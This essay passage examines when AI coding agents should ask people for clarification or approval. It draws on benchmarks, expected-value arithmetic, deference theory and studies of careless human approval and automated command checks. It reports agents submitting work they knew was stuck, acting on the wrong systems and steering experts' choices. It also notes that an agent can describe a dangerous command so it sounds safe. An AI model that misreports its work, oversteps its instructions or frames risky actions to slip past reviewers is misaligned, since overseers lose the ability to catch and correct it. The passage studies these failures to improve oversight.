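Newer models have the same difficulty. Trinh and colleagues put three to five gaps into each of 300 software and database tasks. Given all the information, four leading models from early 2026 solved 75–89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves what to ask, they solved 4–24%. The test is strict because an agent must close every gap to pass. GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing, while Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted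 its work anyway.

In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) had one agent watch for missing information while another wrote the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this pair solved 69.4% of tasks with incomplete descriptions, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a summary of the study's June revision, an agent that couldn't ask solved 54.8%, and one with complete descriptions solved 70.4%. The pair therefore closed nearly all of the gap between those two. It may have done better than the single agent because an agent busy with its own solution finds it harder to notice the assumptions in it.

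The pair also chose fairly well when not to ask. It asked questions on 69% of the tasks, about three per task. It solved 76.9% of the rest, almost the same as the 77.6% for the agent that couldn't ask. With another model, Kimi K2.6, the pair asked on 87% of tasks and averaged nearly nine questions, but it also solved 69.4%.

*CONTRA* (October 2026) argues that methods like this still miss necessary questions because they leave the decision to the model. Its own method collects many possible questions, then keeps those whose answers would change how the program behaves, which is close to a value-of-information test. With both methods limited to five questions, it found the necessary ones more accurately than Edwards and Schuster's method with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5.

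Failing to notice a gap in the instructions is more serious when the agent controls live systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five set-ups, including versions of Claude Code and Codex, on vague instructions for managing servers and similar infrastructure. When it was unclear which system the user meant, the agents often acted on the wrong one. Signs that a mistake would affect many systems changed what the agents did only slightly, although under every theory in the earlier sections, those signs should have made them much more willing to ask.

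### How long an answer stays useful

An agent that thinks first and asks later may get its answer too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* tests this by removing one piece of information from each task and supplying it at a set point, without waiting for the agent to ask. The study covers 84 incomplete tasks and more than 6,000 runs. The table gives the share of cases where at least one of three attempts succeeded, for short tasks using software tools and for code repairs.

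| Missing information | Never supplied | Supplied 10% of the way through | 50% | 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Data source, tool tasks | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, code repairs | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Data source, code repairs | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

In the tool tasks, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it halfway through was nearly worthless. An agent that has spent 30 steps building a table of calendar quarters has to start again if the user meant fiscal ones. Information about the data source lost its value more gradually, perhaps because the agent could partly compensate by exploring.

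According to the paper's abstract, clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The table supports this only for the data source in tool tasks, and only at the 90% point. In code repairs, late information was still much better than none, which makes sense because an agent can rewrite code more easily than it can withdraw an email. Each row is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of model and task, so small differences mean little.

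In a separate test of 300 sessions, three models could choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Judging by the tool tasks, even the models that asked would have learned the goal too late. These models are about a year old, and the study hasn't been repeated on current ones.

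Agents have to explore before they know what to ask, but they can still ask early, because reading files and inspecting a database don't commit them to anything. A sensible order is to read first, ask about the goal before building anything, and ask about details as they come up. Wang and colleagues showed that an agent has a further reason to ask early when it expects the human to take a long time to reply.

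### Will better models need to ask less?

A better model might infer from context what a weaker one has to ask about. An experienced assistant asks fewer questions than a new one, and most users would prefer an agent that gets things right without asking.

There is good evidence that an agent can sometimes do without asking. In Edwards and Schuster's tests, the agent that couldn't ask still solved 54.8% of the tasks, more than three-quarters of what it could solve with complete descriptions. Much of the missing detail was evidently either inferable or unnecessary. The hardest benchmarks can't show how common this is, because their designers exclude tasks that agents can solve without asking. Trinh and colleagues, for instance, kept a task only if their reference models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking, so their results show only what happens when inference fails.

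Agents can also learn about a user over time. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* tests whether coding assistants can use earlier sessions to resolve ambiguous requests. This should work well for stable habits, such as a preferred programming style, and would spare the user from answering the same question repeatedly. One reader of the paper pointed out the risk that an assistant will apply outdated preferences to new problems.

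So far, though, greater capability hasn't reliably made models better at recognising what information they lack. Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between a model's size or release date and its tendency to admit ignorance. In Ask2Decide, GPT-6.1 Sol made the best first plans and also asked the most questions.

Better reasoning also can't make up for missing information. Suppose vehicle 1 has to return early on one morning in 20, for reasons the records don't show. Even the best possible forecaster can then be only 95% sure that the usual deadline applies. If a failed plan loses 100 and a question subtracts 1, asking prevents an average loss of 5 each morning and is well worth it. If the agent had the driver's calendar, it could look up the change and might not need to ask.

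Better models will probably ask fewer questions about things that leave evidence, such as habits, conventions and past decisions. They may need to ask more about everything else, because people will give them longer tasks in which an early wrong assumption spoils more of the work.

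## What is a human's answer worth?

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that the overseer answers correctly. Suppose instead that she errs with probability e, whether or not anyone needs the folder. As before, nine folders in ten are unneeded, a correct deletion gains 10, a mistaken one loses 100 and asking subtracts 1. If the agent does whatever she says, asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 100 − 1 = 8 − 19e

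This beats leaving the folder alone only if e is below about 0.42. Her errors also make the access logs more useful. If the logs are never wrong, her mistakes can affect only the 40% of folders that the logs don't settle.

| Overseer | Ask straight away | Check the logs, ask only if they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 8 | 8.1 |
| Errs 10% of the time | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| Errs 30% of the time | 2.3 | 5.8 |
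| Approves everything | −2 | 4.1 |

If the overseer approves everything, following her answer has the same result as deleting without asking, which is worth −1. The question takes off another 1, for a total of −2. An agent that knew she approves everything could ignore her approval and leave the folder, but it would still lose 1 for asking. The agent's best plan with this overseer is to check the logs and never ask, which is worth 4.9.

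Often an overseer makes only one kind of mistake. If she never refuses a good deletion but catches only a share s of the bad ones, asking is worth 10s − 2. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if she catches more than a fifth of the bad deletions, which sounds very easy.

### Trusting someone with every decision

Wängberg and colleagues' inequality for the off-switch game gives the condition for leaving a single decision to a fallible human. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and Salow (2021) ask what it takes to trust somebody's judgement for every decision.

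Philosophers had mostly treated deference as a constraint on your own probabilities, as *Deference Done Right* also does. Under the best-known principle, Reflection, if you learn that the expert's probability is 95%, yours should become 95%. Reflection fails when the expert is modest, meaning that she isn't certain her own opinion deserves deference, because adopting her 95% would then mean trusting her opinion more than she does.

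Dorst and colleagues define deference through decisions instead. An agent defers to an expert if, whatever the available options, it would rather have the choice made with her probabilities than with its own. This is equivalent to a condition on estimates. For any quantity X and any number t,

E(X | her estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

where E is the agent's own expectation. So if the agent learns only that she thinks a folder is at least 80% likely to be unneeded, it must think so too. It doesn't have to end up with the same number as she does.

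For example, suppose the overseer assigns a probability of 95% to "nobody needs this folder" whenever it is true and 40% whenever it is false. She is modest, because she can't tell that she assigns 95% only when the folder is unneeded. The agent knows this about her, and itself assigns the claim a probability of 90%.

If the agent leaves the decision to her, she deletes a folder when her probability that nobody needs it is above 10/11. She therefore deletes every unneeded folder and no others, so handing over is worth 9 before any deduction for asking, the same as a perfect answer. If the agent hears her say 95%, it should be certain that nobody needs the folder rather than adopt 95% as its own probability.

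The difference matters when a mistake loses 1,000, because deleting then requires 99% confidence. She is never that confident, so handing her the decision is worth 0, the same as the agent would get alone. If the agent instead asks for her probability and decides itself, it gets 9. On average, handing the decision to a trusted person is never worse than deciding without her, but it can be worse than asking for her probability and then deciding.

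Trust for every decision is still a demanding standard. She would fail it if she gave unneeded folders only an 85% chance of being unneeded. With a loss of 70 from a mistake, deletion is right only when that chance is above 87.5%, so she would refuse every time, while the agent alone would delete the folder and expect to gain 2.

A weaker variant of Reflection, New Reflection, has the agent adopt what the expert would think if she learned her own probabilities. Dorst and colleagues object that this allows an agent to defer to somebody it regards as an anti-expert. An overseer might give the claim that a folder is unneeded 5% when it is true and 95% when it is false. If she learned which probability she had given, she could work out the truth, so the agent would satisfy New Reflection. But if she made the decision herself, she would delete only the folders that somebody needs.

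### Questions she can answer and questions she can't

No real overseer is trustworthy on every decision, and how far an agent should trust her depends a great deal on what it asks.

When an agent asks for clarification, it usually asks about something the user knows and it doesn't, such as which quarters she meant or whether her team still uses a folder. There is seldom a better source than the user, although she can be wrong or forgetful, and people often leave out the fact that matters, as the participants in Ask2Decide did.

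A user who is asked to approve a command may know less than the agent. To judge the command properly, she has to know what it will do as well as what she wants, and the agent has read the files and she hasn't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. One agent asked to run a setup script, which looked routine, but approving it authorised whatever code the script contained.

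The form of the question matters when the overseer can be wrong. It made no difference earlier in the deletion example because the overseer knew all the facts. If she is right 95% of the time about whether her team needs a folder, asking her whether they need it is worth 7.05. If she sees only a line of code and approves it without understanding it, asking is worth −2.

### How carefully people check

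Anthropic has published the most data on how people answer these requests, mainly from Claude Code, its agent for programmers. In March 2026, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A perfect overseer would approve 90% of the deletions in the running example, and more if the agent were better, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Measuring carelessness requires knowing which requests were bad.

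Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

At 13.6%, asking in the deletion example is worth about −0.6, so the agent should leave the folder alone instead of asking. The decline from 17% to 5% over a session also lowers the worth of each later question by 1.2, more than the 1 the agent subtracts for asking. The usual calculation leaves this out because it subtracts for the time a question takes but not for making the next answer worse.

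These numbers are probably worse than they would be for people working on their own projects. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. Still, the catch rate would have to be several times higher than 13.6% for asking a human to look like a strong safeguard.

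The same users are much less compliant about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. Plans come up less often than commands, and they concern what users want, which users are well placed to judge. Some rejections must be changes of mind or matters of taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors. But it does suggest that people who approve commands with little scrutiny can still say no.

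People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a repost of Anthropic's summary of its February 2026 study, reports that new users let Claude Code act without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* explains that Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in, though interruptions are rare in both groups.

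That is a reasonable way to supervise if the user notices problems in time, but she may instead have grown tired of the prompts. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, some users turn the prompts off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks off.

On the most complex tasks, Claude pauses to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to Anthropic's summary. Asking more on harder tasks is the right tendency, but the count doesn't show whether Claude asked about the things that mattered.

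### Answers that repeat the agent's opinion

Even a careful human can give an uninformative answer if the agent has already told her which option it favours. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. Where more than one choice was reasonable, the agent favoured an option the researchers had assigned at random, and the analysts went with it 86% of the time.

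Some analysts would have chosen the recommended option anyway, so 86% overstates the agent's influence. Agreeing wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the choices were matters of judgement. But the agent learns little from an analyst who would have agreed with any recommendation. If it treats that agreement as independent confirmation, it will become more confident without good reason.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

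Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these problems get worse the longer people work with agents. Part of their argument is about attention. A user has to do her own work while also judging each of the agent's steps as an expert would, keeping track of the plan and foreseeing what might go wrong. The agent produces material faster than she can read it, so she falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

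The other part concerns skill. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues think the same is happening with AI agents. They add that because developers train models on human feedback, careless approval could teach a model that bad actions are acceptable.

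The tester study supports the argument about attention well. The argument about skill is plausible but harder to assess, because much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from short studies of tasks like essay writing. The MASAI trial of breast screening is evidence that human judgement and automation can work well together. But the radiologists in that trial were looking for one well-defined thing, and the software directed their attention to suspicious areas instead of requiring them to confirm everything it did.

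*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most research on overseeing AI as either artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument. Anthropic's tester study uses an artificial task of this kind, and the position paper is mostly argument.

### One person and an army of agents

This gets harder when one person supervises many agents. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week. Employees have responded by monitoring their agents and building tools to see what they are doing, which the report calls "meta-work". Wang and colleagues, citing the same report, say that some employees build tools to sort the agents' competing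 requests.

Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the agents spend more time waiting for people than working, and that the report never discusses whether keeping them busy matters to the business. Leaving an agent waiting does little harm if nobody needs its work yet, and an employee may do much more harm by approving things quickly to keep her agents busy. Anthropic has gone further with agents than most companies, so other workplaces may come to resemble it, or it may just be unusual.

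### Asking less, and about other things

The simplest remedy is to stop asking people questions they answer badly. On most of its paid plans, Claude Code now relies by default on an automated check of each command. In the tester study, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The study planted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how much harmless work the check would have blocked.

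Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is consistent with the other findings if people review few enough actions to do it properly.

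*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, suggests that an agent should confirm the goal and scope before it starts. This would replace some approval requests with a clarifying question, which the user is better able to answer. The study also proposes letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some altogether.

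*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting how many requests each reviewer handles. If the queue grows too long, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. It also recommends planting known errors among the requests and measuring what share the reviewers catch, which is the number all of these calculations need. A company whose reviewers caught one in ten planted deletions would know that its approval step was worse than useless in a case like the deletion example.

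### Showing what is at stake

Improving the prompts could help as much as sending fewer of them. Instead of showing the overseer a command, the agent could tell her that it is about to delete 4,000 files, that a colleague opened one of them last week and that there is no backup. If this raised the share of bad deletions she catches from 13.6% to 50%, asking would be worth 3 instead of −0.6. Even if the longer message doubled the burden of asking to 2, asking would still be worth 2. This supports the deliberate friction that Mitchell and colleagues want at important moments. They also suggest rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue.

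Who writes the description matters too. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that connects models to their tools, points out that an agent can explain a dangerous command in a way that makes it sound safe. It recommends showing the software's own reason for the warning before the agent's explanation. It might also help to ask the human for her opinion before showing her the agent's, because Mitchell and colleagues report that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

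There is little direct evidence that any of this works. *From Delegation to Action Approval* only hypothesizes that previewing an action's effects leads to better decisions, not just more confident ones. It also hypothesizes that people review less closely as requests accumulate, and the tester study now gives that hypothesis some support.

### Batching

An agent can also batch its questions. Suppose the 1 that it subtracts for asking consists of 0.8 for interrupting the overseer and 0.2 for the time she takes to answer. Asking about ten folders separately subtracts 10, while asking about all ten in one message subtracts 2.8, a saving of 0.72 per folder. But each additional percentage point of bad deletions that she misses loses 0.1 per folder. If the long list makes her miss another eight in every hundred bad deletions, batching loses 0.8 per folder, which is more than it saves.

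Batching therefore looks safer for clarification, where each item needs its own answer, than for approval, where she can accept the whole list with one click. Wang and colleagues note that people often check on their agents in sessions and answer several questions at once. An agent should then have its questions ready when a session starts, though their model allows only one answer per period and they leave multiple answers to future work.

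### Undo in place of approval

Prior approval matters less when someone can reverse a mistake. In the deletion example, moving the folder to an archive for a month is worth 7.8, as calculated earlier. Asking is worth 8 − 19e, so archiving is better once the overseer's error rate, e, exceeds about 1%.

This depends on somebody noticing the loss. Suppose the owner of a needed folder misses it within the month only half the time, and otherwise the folder is permanently lost. Archiving is then worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 100) = 2.95, and asking is better unless e is above about 27%. Undo works best where a mistake soon becomes obvious, as when a website goes down. It works badly for files that people open once a year, and not at all for an email that has already reached a customer.

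Undo also lets the human judge an unfamiliar command by comparing what happened with what she wanted, instead of having to predict what the command will do.

### When the decision is hers to make

If a folder belongs to the overseer, she is entitled to keep it even if it is useless. The agent may be right that it is useless, but that doesn't give it permission to delete it. The reasoning so far implies that the agent should consult her less, and eventually not at all, if it becomes a better judge than she is of which folders matter, which seems wrong for folders that belong to her.

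The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's influential service conception of authority, which *Against Deference to Authority* examines, doesn't explain this. It holds that authority is justified when people act better on the reasons they have by following it than by deliberating themselves. An overseer would lose this kind of authority over an agent as soon as the agent judged better than she did.

The article also discusses justified habits of obedience as a replacement for Raz's idea that an order displaces some of a person's other reasons. An agent could make a habit of asking before every deletion because the habit does more good than harm overall. But this argument is still instrumental, and it gets weaker as the agent improves.

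Ownership is another reason to ask, because the owner's "yes" gives the agent permission as well as information. In the earlier example of the folder with a backup, a mistaken deletion loses only 5. Deleting at once is worth 8.5 and asking a perfect overseer is worth 8, so the calculation favours deleting. But if the agent may not delete without the owner's permission, it should ask, even though asking is worth 0.5 less.

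Now suppose she approves everything. Her answer carries no information, but asking is still worth 7.5, compared with 0 for leaving the folder, because her "yes" permits the deletion. If there is no backup, asking her is worth −2, so the agent should leave the folder alone. Her authority means that the agent can't delete the folder without a "yes", but it doesn't have to ask in every case.

What people mean by ownership seems closer to a constraint on which actions are available to the agent than to a penalty for acting without permission. If the usual formula subtracted a penalty of 20, the agent would override her whenever it expected to gain more than 20 by doing so. People don't normally think that anyone may ignore ownership for a large enough benefit, except perhaps in an emergency.

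Authority also affects whom the agent should ask. In the case of the lost family photos, Nick Davidov gave the approval, but the desktop was his wife's. On a shared drive, the person who gave the agent its task may have no right to approve deleting a colleague's folder, even if she understands the request well.

A person can also give permission in advance. If a user tells an agent to stop asking before it deletes her own temporary files, it has permission to delete them, even though it has learned nothing about any particular file. If she switches off every prompt after the fiftieth interruption, it is less clear what she has permitted. She may trust the agent with everything on her computer, or she may only want the prompts to stop.
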